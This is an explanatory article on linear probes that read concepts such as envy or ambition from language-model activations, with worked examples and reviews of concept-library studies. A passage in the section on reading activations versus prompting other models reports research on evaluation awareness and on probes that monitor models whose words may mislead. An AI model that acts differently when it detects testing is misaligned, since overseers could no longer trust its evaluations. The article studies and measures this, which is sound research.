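# Reading concepts from a language model's activations with labelled classifiers

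## What a concept classifier measures

A concept classifier, or probe, is a small statistical model that takes the internal numbers of a language model and returns a score for one concept, such as envy or legal language. Companies use probes to catch dangerous requests while a language model is in use, and researchers use them to find out what information about a text is available at each stage of the model's processing. A concept library is a collection of many classifiers applied together, and the largest libraries have tens of thousands.

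### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Berlin" may become "Ber" and "lin"). It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for every token, using that token's old list and the lists of the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. In Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence yields about 1.3 million numbers.

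A token's activation gains information about the preceding text as it passes through the model's layers. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained classifiers for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on the activation of the last token of a short text. Before the first layer, where the activation depends only on that token, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. It was well above 50% at every later layer. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so an activation reflects only its own token and the text before it.

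### From an activation to a score

A direction is another list of numbers, as long as the activation. To get a score, multiply the two lists position by position and add up the products. This sum is the dot product. Suppose that activations had three numbers instead of 4,096. The activation (2, −1, 3) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) give

2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6

The direction here has length one, so the score is how far the activation extends along it. Components at right angles to the direction don't affect the score, so the activation (2, 50, 3) also scores 3.6. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) uses unit directions for concepts such as "located in France", where the activation for "Paris" should score high and the one for "Tokyo" low. Many classifiers also add a constant b and apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1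 + e⁻ˣ), to the result x, which gives a number between 0 and 1. This number looks like a probability, but predictions scored 0.8 are not necessarily right 80% of the time.

Here is what a library of three classifiers might return for one sentence. The sentence and the scores are invented.

| Token | Envy | Family | Legal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | −0.4 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| hated | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.3 |
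| that | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| her | 0.7 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| sister | 1.3 | 3.6 | −1.0 |
| had | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| inherited | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| the | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| house | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| . | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 2.0 for all three concepts, envy matches from "inherited" onward, although no word in the sentence names it. The envy score is still low at "hated" because the activation there cannot reflect the house, which comes seven tokens later. The score for legal language rises at "inherited", a word common in wills, but stays below the threshold. Whether the whole sentence counts as a match for envy depends on the pooling, because the maximum score is 3.2, above the threshold, and the mean is 1.46, below it. A reader might object that Mara is resentful rather than envious, and settling that requires a definition of envy.

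Real classifier output follows a similar pattern. Abdelwahab and colleagues plot the ambition score in layer 13 of Llama-3-8B word by word through a story. The score rises above 0.5 as new words imply ambition and falls again when the story moves on.

### Why concepts might lie along directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the expectation that concepts have their own directions in a model's activations, but nothing guarantees that a given concept does. Its common form dates from 2022: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." The idea is older. In 2013, researchers noticed that, in the vectors a network had learned for single words, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same step led from male to female in both pairs. The pattern doesn't hold reliably. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear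 Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on earlier tests but under 30% on a larger one.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothesis some theoretical support. It shows that, in a simplified model of text, the usual way of training a language model, gradient descent on next-token prediction, favours linear representations of concepts. Lee and colleagues point out a mismatch that nobody has explained: this theory covers only the last layer, but experimenters keep finding the clearest directions in the middle layers.

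Some concepts that a network uses have directions, but not all do. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, which needs two dimensions. We therefore can't assume that a new concept will have a direction. A classifier's accuracy also depends on how the concept is stated. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which linear classifiers read the board from the activations of a small model trained on the game Othello. The classifiers were right 62–75% of the time when distinguishing black pieces from white, but reached 99% when distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

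Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the name "linear representation hypothesis" covers several different claims. One is that adding a fixed vector v to an activation changes the concept. Another is that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with weights w, recovers the concept. A third is that an activation is a sum of many concept vectors. Both v and w are lists of 4,096 numbers, but they are different kinds of object. If we change the activations' coordinates with an invertible matrix A, so that h becomes Ah, then v must become Av, while w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep the score w·h the same.

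A concept classifier relies only on the claim about weightings. Lee and colleagues propose limiting even that claim to one model, one layer, one concept and one body of text at a time. They count the concept as linearly represented in that setting if some linear readout keeps the average error below a stated tolerance. On this view, a library of ten thousand classifiers depends on ten thousand claims that must each be tested separately.

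### From thermometers to libraries

Linear classifiers trained on hidden layers, called probes, became a standard tool in image recognition. They measure how easily a linear classifier can extract information from a layer. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a probe to each of many layers in networks that sort photographs into categories. They compared probes to thermometers because probes take a reading without changing the network. In a network called ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the raw image to 31% after the sixteenth block of layers. The deeper layers cannot contain more information about a photograph than its pixels do, because the network computes them from the pixels. The error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to extract.

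A year later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked for labels for the units that an image network already had. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its values were in the top 0.5% and compared these with the regions that existing datasets labelled for 1,197 visual concepts. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the two regions' combined area, which is a low threshold for calling a unit a "lamp" detector. A unit that responded to something outside the 1,197 concepts could not get the right label. For the units that people could interpret in the deepest layer tested, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the labels that other people had written.

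Early probes of language models likewise detected properties from fixed lists, such as parts of speech and verb tense. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, describes the field's move since then to open vocabularies, in which a concept is anything a person can put into a phrase. There are now three ways to get a library of such concepts.

The direct way to read a concept from a model's activations is to collect texts with and without the concept and train a classifier on the activations they produce. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a closely related method to build a library of emotions. Its researchers listed 171 emotion words, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters experience each emotion, ran the stories back through the model and extracted a direction for each word. The number of examples per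 concept varies widely between studies. Abdelwahab and colleagues used between 8,296 and 15,350 for each of four concepts, while Wu and colleagues used 144 for each of 500. Whoever builds a library has to decide which concepts to include and find examples for each one.

Researchers can also find the features first and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features, supplies thousands of features at once, and a language model then drafts a label for each. Researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance, but they also can't ensure that a particular concept, such as envy, will have a feature.

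Finally, a developer can train the model itself with concept labels, so that the library is part of the model. Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, has 33,732 "known" concepts of this kind and 101,196 "unknown" ones. Only the people who train a model can do this, whereas anyone who can read a finished model's activations can add classifiers or an autoencoder.

### Counting right and wrong matches

Suppose that 10,000 passages include 100 that express envy. The base rate is then 1%. A classifier with a fixed threshold might do this:

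| | Match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Envy absent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier matches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of matches that are correct, here 90 out of 585, or 15%. The false positive rate is the share of envy-free passages that the classifier matches, here 5%. On a test set with 5,000 passages of each kind, the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, would make 4,500 correct matches and 250 false ones, a precision of 95%. Most published tests use balanced sets, but most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so readers need the base rate to judge a reported precision.

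AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two passages with envy score 3 and 1, and two without it score 2 and 0, the passage with envy scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Because AUROC compares one positive with one negative at a time, the base rate does not affect it. This makes it useful for comparing methods but a poor guide to how many matches will be wrong.

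In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The best design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the data they used to choose among designs. But on their test data, at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless conversations, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. If one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, the probe would correctly flag 43 conversations in every 10,000 and wrongly flag 99.

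### Reading activations or asking another model

Training a classifier on activations is a roundabout way to find out whether a passage expresses envy. One could instead give another language model the passage and a definition of envy, and ask whether the definition applies. This requires no training examples, and one can change the definition by editing a sentence.

Wu and colleagues compared several ways of detecting 500 concepts in text. Directions computed by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it had a mean AUROC of 0.942. Asking a language model whether the concept was present scored 0.929, and a classifier that only counted words, without using activations, scored 0.914. Sparse autoencoder features, used with their existing labels, scored 0.695, at least partly because the labels were poor. A language model had written the positive examples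 to fit each concept, and such texts tend to contain words that reveal their topic, so this test leaves little room for methods that use activations to outperform word counts.

Prompted language models are an alternative to probes, but they often also supply the labels that probes are scored against. Abdelwahab and colleagues labelled their examples with a prompted language model, after refining the prompt until the model's labels matched human labels more than 90% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues labelled their test data with GPT-4o and checked some of the labels by hand. A probe's accuracy in such studies is largely a measure of how well it matches another model's labels.

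One reason to read activations is that they may carry information that never reaches the text. Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that a prompted classifier can only infer what the monitored model represents from the model's language, which fails if that language is misleading. The evidence so far is suggestive. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use. In all six models studied, a probe separated benchmark questions from real user prompts, with a peak AUROC above 0.7, while a judging model gave at least 93.9% of the outputs its lowest score for any mention of being tested. The probe may have partly learned other differences between benchmark questions and user prompts, such as subject and format. But adding the probe's direction to the activations raised the judge's scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, which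 is hard to explain by format alone.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports more discouraging results. The best of ten probes reached a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and several directions obtained by contrasting two sets of prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, about chance level.

The other, much stronger reason is that classifiers need little extra computation. A model processing a text computes the activations anyway, and one more concept at one layer of Llama-3-8B adds only 4,096 multiplications per token. Ten thousand concepts add about 41 million, roughly half a percent of the approximately eight billion that the model itself needs for the token. A judging model asked about each concept separately would have to process the text ten thousand times. If no model was going to process the text otherwise, the classifiers require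 one pass through a model, but the whole library can share it.

Measured savings are in line with this. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes are about a million times cheaper to run than medium-sized language models with similar AUROC. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes for cyber-attack requests matched prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, each team put months of design work into a single concept, and an entry in a library of thousands will not get that attention. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods, accepting the probe's extreme scores and sending only the uncertain 8% of cases to a language model. The error rate was lower than with either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

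## Choosing and defining the concepts

A classifier for envy learns whatever separates the texts labelled "envy" from the texts labelled "not envy". If all the texts without envy are about tax law, it may learn to detect tax law and still do well on its own test. So before training, someone has to write down a definition of envy and find texts that fit it and texts that don't.

### From a word to a definition

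Political scientists label large collections of documents, and they keep their definitions in a document called a codebook. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) describes the aim as turning a broad "background" concept into a precise one that researchers can measure. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) has a template for the entries, with a definition of at most ten words, rules for when the answer is yes or no, borderline cases, and a few related expressions. An entry for envy might look like this:

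| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Discontent at another's advantage that one lacks and wants |
| Yes | A runner resents a teammate's medal and wishes she had won it |
| No | A runner is angry that a teammate cheated |
| Borderline | A runner says "I envy you your holiday" and means it kindly |
| Related expressions | covet, begrudge, resent, jealous of, wish it were mine |

Mara, from the earlier example, hated that her sister had inherited the house. She could be envious or only resentful. Abdelwahab and colleagues define envy as resentment or discontent at another person's perceived advantage, which the subject lacks and either wants or thinks necessary. Resentment is one part of envy under this definition, so whether Mara is envious depends on whether she wanted the house. The sentence suggests that she did but doesn't state it, so the entry also needs a rule for implied cases.

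They arrived at this definition through two or three rounds of trial and error. They wrote a draft, had a language model produce examples without seeing the draft, and labelled the examples independently, using both the draft and their own intuition. They then added anything their intuition had relied on that was missing from the draft, and removed features that turned out not to matter.

A written definition can still leave many cases unclear. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses a published codebook for credit claiming, in which politicians take credit for benefits to their voters. Independent coders who applied it reached an agreement of only about 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When a model's label differs from the reference label, the model may have misapplied a clear rule, the codebook may have no rule for the case, or the reference label may be doubtful.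 Anyone who counts all such differences as model errors will try to fix the model even when the problem is in the codebook or the reference label.

Language models may ignore the definition they are given. *Codebook LLMs* tested open models on three real codebooks, one of them with 142 categories, and found that some models did not reliably follow the instructions. These models may instead rely on the meaning they learned in training. For a word like "envy", the everyday meaning and the definition mostly agree, so the failure is easy to miss. A simple check is to replace "envy" in the prompt with a made-up word, keep the definition, and see whether the labels change.

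### Broad, narrow and overlapping concepts

The same sentence about Mara could count as an example of negative emotion, envy, or envy between siblings. A match on a narrower concept is more informative, but narrower concepts are rarer, which makes examples harder to find and lowers precision. How narrow a concept should be depends on what someone will do with a match. A company that screens messages for threats doesn't need separate classifiers for threats made by letter and threats made by phone.

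Synonyms are a simpler case, since few people need separate classifiers for "big" and "large". *Conceptizer* (2026) builds its concepts by merging word senses whose lists of synonyms overlap. Two lists merge if they share at least two words and the shared words make up at least a third of the distinct words across the two lists. For example, {big, large, huge} and {large, huge, vast, giant} share two of five words, or 40%, so they would become one concept. This produces 9,061 concepts covering 49,387 words.

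Other concepts overlap without being synonyms. One positive example for envy in the Toronto data is a speaker who wants to wear another athlete's Olympic gold medal while the crowd cheers. This is arguably ambition too. With a separate yes-or-no classifier for each concept, a text can correctly match both. But if a library uses the positive examples of one concept as negative examples for the others, the ambition classifier learns that the medal example is *not* ambition. Many pairs are bound to be this close in a library such as Anthropic's, which has 171 emotion words.

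### Near neighbours as negative examples

A hard negative is a text that resembles the positive examples but falls outside the definition. One way to write hard negatives is to take the definition apart and remove one requirement at a time. These sentences are invented:

| Text | Missing requirement | Envy? |
|---|---|---|
| Mara hated that her sister had inherited the house Mara wanted. | None | Yes |
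| Mara was glad that her sister had inherited the house Mara wanted. | Discontent | No |
| Mara hated that her sister had lost the house Mara wanted. | The other person's advantage | No |
| Mara, who wanted nothing herself, hated that her sister had inherited the house and their brother had not. | Wanting the advantage | No |

All four sentences are about a family and a house, so a classifier can't use either subject to separate the positive sentence from the negatives. Dislike doesn't separate them well either, because two of the three negatives contain "hated". If the negatives were about train timetables, a classifier that only detected family quarrels would label every sentence correctly.

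*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a quicker version that uses 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the word that expresses the concept. Its example is gender, with one female and one male sentence in each pair. This works well when a single word expresses the concept, but no single word expresses envy. Changing "hated" to "glad" removes the envy from Mara's sentence, but 25 pairs of that kind would produce a classifier for dislike.

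Rules can also generate hard negatives automatically. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) applies five rules to written definitions. One replaces a key word with its opposite, so "a sustained increase in prices" becomes "a sustained decrease in prices". Another swaps in a definition of a different kind of thing, such as a technology company in place of the capital of France, though this negative is easy to tell apart. Whether an opposite is a true negative depends on the concept: falling prices are a negative example of inflation but a positive example of price changes. The same five rules generate both the training and the test examples, so a good test score shows only that the model can handle those five.

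### Four concepts from start to finish

The University of Toronto study by Abdelwahab and colleagues shows the whole process on a small scale. They chose ambition, investigation, democracy and envy to cover several kinds of human-related concept, and they describe the choice as somewhat arbitrary.

They wanted positive and negative examples that differed only in the concept. To control the style, they took 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from novels and other English books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and used them as templates. GPT-4o then wrote a positive and a negative example for each template it received, copying the sentence structure and changing the meaning. The prompts also set a context, such as sport, politics or social media, and changed it every five examples. Here is one result for ambition:

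| Role | Text |
|---|---|
| Template | "I want the girls to understand this," said Miss Anstice with decision. |
| Ambition present | "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently. |
| Ambition absent | "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty. |

This is a good pair because both examples have a speaker, a confident tone and followers, but only Jake has a goal. Other pairs match less well. In one pair for democracy, the positive example proposes that an online community decide something, while the negative example is a remark about a selfie.

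Most of the negative examples are deliberately easy to tell apart from the positives. The prompt asked for text with no relevance to the concept and ruled out even the concept's opposite. A few closely related examples were still included, such as a narrator who admires someone's profile picture and leaves a kind comment. But with so few of these, the envy classifier could score well in both training and testing without learning to distinguish envy from, say, anger at a cheat.

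To keep the task from being trivial, the researchers removed pairs that contained the name of the concept or a close synonym, such as "envious" or "jealous". Two of the five positive examples for envy printed in the paper still give the answer away, because they contain "discontent", a word from the definition in the language model's prompt.

#### Checking the labels

A model asked for an example of ambition doesn't always write one, so the researchers used a second prompt to have GPT-4o label every example again, using the definition. They kept only pairs in which GPT-4o labelled one example positive and the other negative. With the final version of this prompt, its labels matched human labels on 98% of the examples for ambition, 93% for envy, and 92% for both investigation and democracy.

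These figures are probably somewhat high. Four people labelled the examples for ambition and envy, with substantial agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect), but the researchers then dropped the examples on which people disagreed or were unsure. These were presumably the hardest ones, and made up 37 of 397 for ambition and 29 of 500 for envy. Only one person labelled the examples for investigation and democracy, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed. The researchers also revised the prompt against the same examples they used to report its accuracy, so agreement may be lower on other examples.

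#### Accuracy by layer and size

Classifiers were trained for each layer of seven open models, with 70% of the examples used for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers that read the last token's activation in Llama-3-8B.

| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 | Layer 15, 80 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 81% | 91% | 92% | 80% |
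| Investigation | 83% | 90% | 92% | 79% |
| Democracy | 79% | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| Envy | 84% | 95% | 94% | 87% |

Most of the improvement comes in the first half of the model. The last column shows the results of a test of whether a classifier with 4,096 adjustable weights could be learning the concept from the training examples instead of finding it in the activations. For this test, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They computed these directions from the templates, described each activation by its position along the first few, and trained much smaller classifiers on those positions.

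With 40 parameters, accuracy at layer 15 was between 73% and 82%, and with 80 it was between 79% and 87%. These accuracies are far above chance, but for democracy the error rate at layer 15 rose from 4% to 20%. At layer 32, cutting to 80 parameters lowered accuracy by only three to seven percentage points.

In another check, they trained classifiers on randomised labels and tested them on the true ones. Accuracy fell to about 50%, as it would for any method, since random labels contain nothing to learn. The result therefore doesn't show whether the original classifiers had learned the concepts or something correlated with them.

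Averaging the activations of all the tokens in a text gave 87% accuracy for ambition even before the first layer, where the model hasn't yet combined any words. This average ignores word order, so the choice of words alone is enough to predict the label in most cases. The templates controlled sentence structure fairly well, but not vocabulary.

#### Fifty stories per concept

Short examples don't show whether a classifier can follow a concept through a longer text, so the researchers had a language model write 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept. Each story had three ten-sentence paragraphs without the concept, linked by two sentences that contained it. The researchers used the labelling prompt to check every sentence and discarded stories that broke this pattern.

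The ambition score in layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, averaged over the 50 stories, rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it elsewhere. When the researchers instead averaged the activations of all the words so far, the pattern disappeared, because two sentences of ambition make little difference to an average over a whole story.

This is better evidence than the accuracy on short examples, since the classifiers were not trained on stories. But the researchers chose the layer that worked best for each concept on these same stories, and the best layer varied a lot: 7 for democracy, 10 for envy, 13 for ambition and 31 for investigation. A smooth average over 50 stories can also hide many errors in single sentences. Only one sentence in 16 contains the concept, so a classifier that wrongly matched 10% of the others would produce more false matches than true ones.

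### A dictionary of 40,000 words

Spending this much effort on each concept is impractical when there are 40,000 of them, so Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) used words as concepts in *PaCE*. They took the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American texts printed in 1961, and had GPT-4 write about 30 sentences for each word, with facts from Wikipedia to add variety. They then found a direction for each word by comparing the activations for its sentences with those for other words' sentences.

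This avoids the work of writing definitions but leaves the problems that definitions solve. The word "kill" covers both murder and killing time, and its sentences may mix the two. Luo and colleagues handle this in a way that suits their purpose of removing harmful concepts from a model's activations. They write each activation as a sum of a few directions from the whole dictionary, and they argue that a sentence about killing time will mostly use the directions for "spend" and "time". This doesn't help a library that scores every concept separately. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that a concept may need more than one direction.

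Their negatives are the sentences for other words, most of which have nothing to do with the concept. A direction for "college" mainly has to separate colleges from things like bicycles and soup, so it may not separate them from universities. "College", "university" and "institute" are close together in their map of the directions. The prompt they used to extract activations also names the word before giving the sentence, so the direction may partly reflect the word itself rather than the situation in the sentence.

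Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that single words cannot express higher-level abstractions, topics that develop over several sentences, or specialised ideas. One of their examples is "gradient clipping for recurrent networks", which no single word in the phrase can convey. Style is also difficult because, although a dictionary can include "formal", sentences that describe formality need not be formal.

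### From 44 million chunks to 33,732 concepts

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built a library called Atlas to supply the training labels for their model Steerling-8B. They derived the concepts from the texts by having a language model write free-form descriptions of millions of passages and then grouping the descriptions.

| Step | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Split 6.6 million documents | About 150 tokens per chunk, or 256 for mathematics and code | 44 million chunks |
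| Tag each chunk | 10–15 short phrases on average | 500 million tags, about 14 million of them unique |
| Group similar tags | Clustering by meaning | 80,000 clusters |
| Remove incoherent clusters | Minimum scores for three samples of tags | About 63,000 clusters |
| Name the clusters | A label of one to six words and a one-sentence description | About 62,000 concepts |
| Merge near-duplicates | Similarity above 0.95, then 0.9, then 0.85 | Over 33,000 concepts |

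The tags cover both content and style. A passage about Pokémon characters fishing got "anime" and "adventure" as main topics, "fishing-techniques" as a minor topic and "lighthearted" for tone. At this stage the researchers preferred too many tags to too few, because later steps can merge duplicates but can't recover a concept that was never tagged.

To group the tags, they first used an embedding model to turn each tag into a list of numbers, with similar lists for tags with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters. It assigns each tag to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its tags, and repeats. Tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up in the same cluster. With fewer clusters, unrelated tags were grouped together, while using more than 80,000 mostly split up groups that belonged together.

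Some clusters contained tags that shared words but not meaning. To find them, a language model scored samples of tags from each cluster for coherence, from 1 to 10. A cluster was kept if the tags nearest its centre scored at least 9, a random sample at least 8 and the tags at its edge at least 7. This removed about 17,000 clusters.

The model then named each remaining cluster after seeing 50 to 100 of its tags. Many of the new concepts were near-duplicates, so the researchers linked each concept to any of its 20 nearest neighbours whose similarity was above a threshold, then used an algorithm to find groups of closely linked concepts. A language model wrote one new label for each group. The first pass cut the library to about 39,000 concepts, and later passes with lower thresholds reduced it to just over 33,000. Opposites such as rising and falling prices can also have similar embeddings,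 so the distinctions most likely to be lost in merging are the ones that hard negatives are meant to teach.

The 33,732 labels include 126 that came from fixed lists the researchers wrote, not from the clusters. These lists cover about 80 tones, 38 demographic references and 8 categories relevant to AI alignment. The rest of the library reflects the texts they sampled, so someone who wanted to study emotions would have started from different texts. The sample included a large share of mathematics and code. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and analysis, geometry and algebra together account for more than 3,700.

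One language model, Mistral Small 3.1, wrote the tags, scored and named the clusters, and then judged the results. It rated how well each concept fitted its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.50. The researchers counted a rating of at least 2 as a success, and 98% of the ratings met that threshold. But a 2 means that the concept is weakly present, and a surface-level mention is enough. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher, which is reassuring, but they checked only 50 chunks for the tags and 50 for the concepts.

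### Labels that record only presence

The researchers wanted labels for 1.5 trillion tokens of text, far more than they had tagged, so they trained an annotator, a smaller model that assigns concepts from the library to any chunk of text. The annotator processes the text with a separate embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and does not use Steerling-8B's activations. Its labels are therefore claims about the text, not evidence that Steerling-8B or any other language model represents the concept when processing that text.

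The annotator learned from positive labels only. If the tagging model gave a chunk the tag "missing dog", the chunk got the corresponding concept as a label. A chunk without that tag might have had no missing dog in it, or the model might have used its 10 to 15 tags on other things. So the researchers treated missing labels as unknown. One part of the training used only the positive labels, and another discouraged the annotator from being too confident about concepts that a chunk had no label for.

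This makes precision hard to measure. Suppose that a classifier matches 100 chunks for fishing, and 60 of them have the label. If the other 40 are all mistakes, precision is 60%. If 30 of them are about fishing and simply lack the label, it is 90%. The labels alone can't tell us which. More generally, if the existing labels are correct and a share c of the true matches have one, then

measured precision = c × true precision

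In the second case c is 60/90, or two thirds, and two thirds of 90% is 60%. The value of c is usually unknown and differs between concepts, so low measured precision may only mean that the tagging model seldom mentioned a concept when it was present. Measured recall, on the other hand, will be too high if the labelled cases are the obvious ones, because a test can only count how many of the *labelled* cases a classifier finds.

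The remedy is to check a sample of the unlabelled matches against the definition. Madsen and colleagues did something similar with their language-model judge, which rated 4.93 million of the annotator's labels on chunks held out from training. The average was 2.94, clearly lower than the 3.50 for the original labels, on a scale where 3 means the concept is moderately present. The judge was given only the concepts that the annotator had assigned, so these ratings cannot show how many concepts the annotator missed.

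### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model can give a plausible name to almost any list of words, including one with no common theme. To find out whether this had happened in Atlas, Madsen and colleagues ran a study with human raters. For each concept they listed the words that were unusually common in its chunks, using a ratio called lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "bait" makes up one word in 1,000 in the chunks labelled as fishing and one in 100,000 overall, its lift for fishing is 100.

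Nine people saw such word lists for 100 concepts, without the library's labels. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether it formed a recognisable concept. The rating was 4 or 5 in 55% of the 303 responses, 3 in 27%, and 1 or 2 (the words seemed incoherent) in 17%. So in nearly half of the responses, the words did not form a clearly recognisable concept. Some of the lower ratings may be due to the raters, who were unlikely to be experts in every field from algebra to medicine.

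Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the same word lists, without knowing where the names came from.

| Name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Library label | 3.98 |
| Written by another person | 3.50 |
| Label of a concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Label of a nearby concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

The library labels scored higher than the human ones, and both scored much higher than the labels of neighbouring concepts. This is good evidence that the language model can name a group of words about as well as people can. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the people had only the word list, while the model had seen dozens of tags. It also covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand. The raters judged the names against word lists, not the chunks, so a label could get a 5 and still be wrong for many of the passages that carry it.

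## Training a classifier for each concept

Training a linear classifier for a concept means finding a direction along which activations from texts with the concept score higher than those from texts without it. Methods for finding this direction range from a single subtraction, which is surprisingly difficult to outperform, to a nonlinear model fitted several times.

### Difference in means

This method takes the average activation with the concept and subtracts the average activation without it:

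w = (1/n₊) Σ h₊ − (1/n₋) Σ h₋

Here h₊ and h₋ are the activations of the positive and negative examples, and n₊ and n₋ are how many there are of each. Suppose that activations had only two numbers and that we had four examples:

| Example | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Envy | (6, 3) | 6.6 |
| Envy | (4, 5) | 6.2 |
| No envy | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| No envy | (0, 2) | 1.2 |

The averages are (5, 4) with envy and (1, 1) without it, so the difference is (4, 3). Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6), which produces the scores in the table. A fifth activation, (2, 5), scores

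0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.6

The simplest threshold is halfway between the two groups' average scores. The averages are 6.4 and 1.4, so the threshold is 3.9 and the fifth activation is a match.

The negative examples affect the direction as much as the positive ones do. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average for an opposite concept, such as overclaiming for "intellectual honesty about limits". They treat each concept and its opposite as a single unit, because the same concept with a different opposite gives a different direction. This training includes no neutral text, so the halfway point between the two opposites may be a poor threshold for a neutral document, such as one about tax law.

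A more serious weakness is that the method ignores how the examples spread out around their averages. Take four other activations:

| | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| Envy | (1, −3) | (1, 5) |
| No envy | (−1, −5) | (−1, 3) |

The difference in means is (2, 2). The short text with envy scores −4 along this direction and the long text without envy scores 4, so the classifier wrongly ranks the text without envy higher. The first number alone would separate the groups perfectly, but the second varies so much with length that it outweighs the first.

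### Logistic regression

Logistic regression looks for weights w and a constant b that make p = sigmoid(w·h + b) close to 1 for positive examples and close to 0 for negative ones. It minimises

−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The first part penalises confident mistakes heavily. A prediction of 0.9 for a true case costs 0.1, and a prediction of 0.01 costs 4.6. The second part is regularisation, a penalty on large weights whose strength is λ.

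Training can start with all weights at zero and repeatedly move them a small step along Σ (y − p)h. At the start p is 0.5 for every example, so if there are equal numbers of positives and negatives, the first step is along the difference in means. After that, y − p is close to zero for examples the classifier already gets right, so the steps depend mostly on the examples it still gets wrong. For the short and long texts above, the direction turns from (2, 2) towards (1, 0), which separates the groups.

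Regularisation matters because a classifier with 4,096 weights trained on 144 passages can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Strong regularisation keeps the weights near their starting point, which keeps the direction close to the difference in means. Choosing between the two methods is therefore partly a matter of choosing λ.

Tuning λ by hand for thousands of concepts is impractical. Wu and colleagues tuned the training settings on ten concepts and then used those settings for 500. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) uses one strong penalty for every concept, with ridge regression, which adds the same kind of penalty but fits the labels by least squares.

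### Training one direction to detect and to steer

Wu and colleagues introduced rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which trains a single direction to score highly on tokens that express a concept and to make the model write about that concept when added to its activations. Adding a direction to change a model's output is called steering.

Each training step first scores every token, replacing negative scores with zero:

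aᵢ = max(0, w·hᵢ)

It then averages the k highest scores and adds that multiple of w to every token's activation. If four tokens score 0, 3, 1 and 5 and k is 2, the average is 4, so each activation h becomes h + 4w. The model continues its computation from the changed activations, and training adjusts w to minimise

−Σ log P(next token) + λ Σ aᵢ

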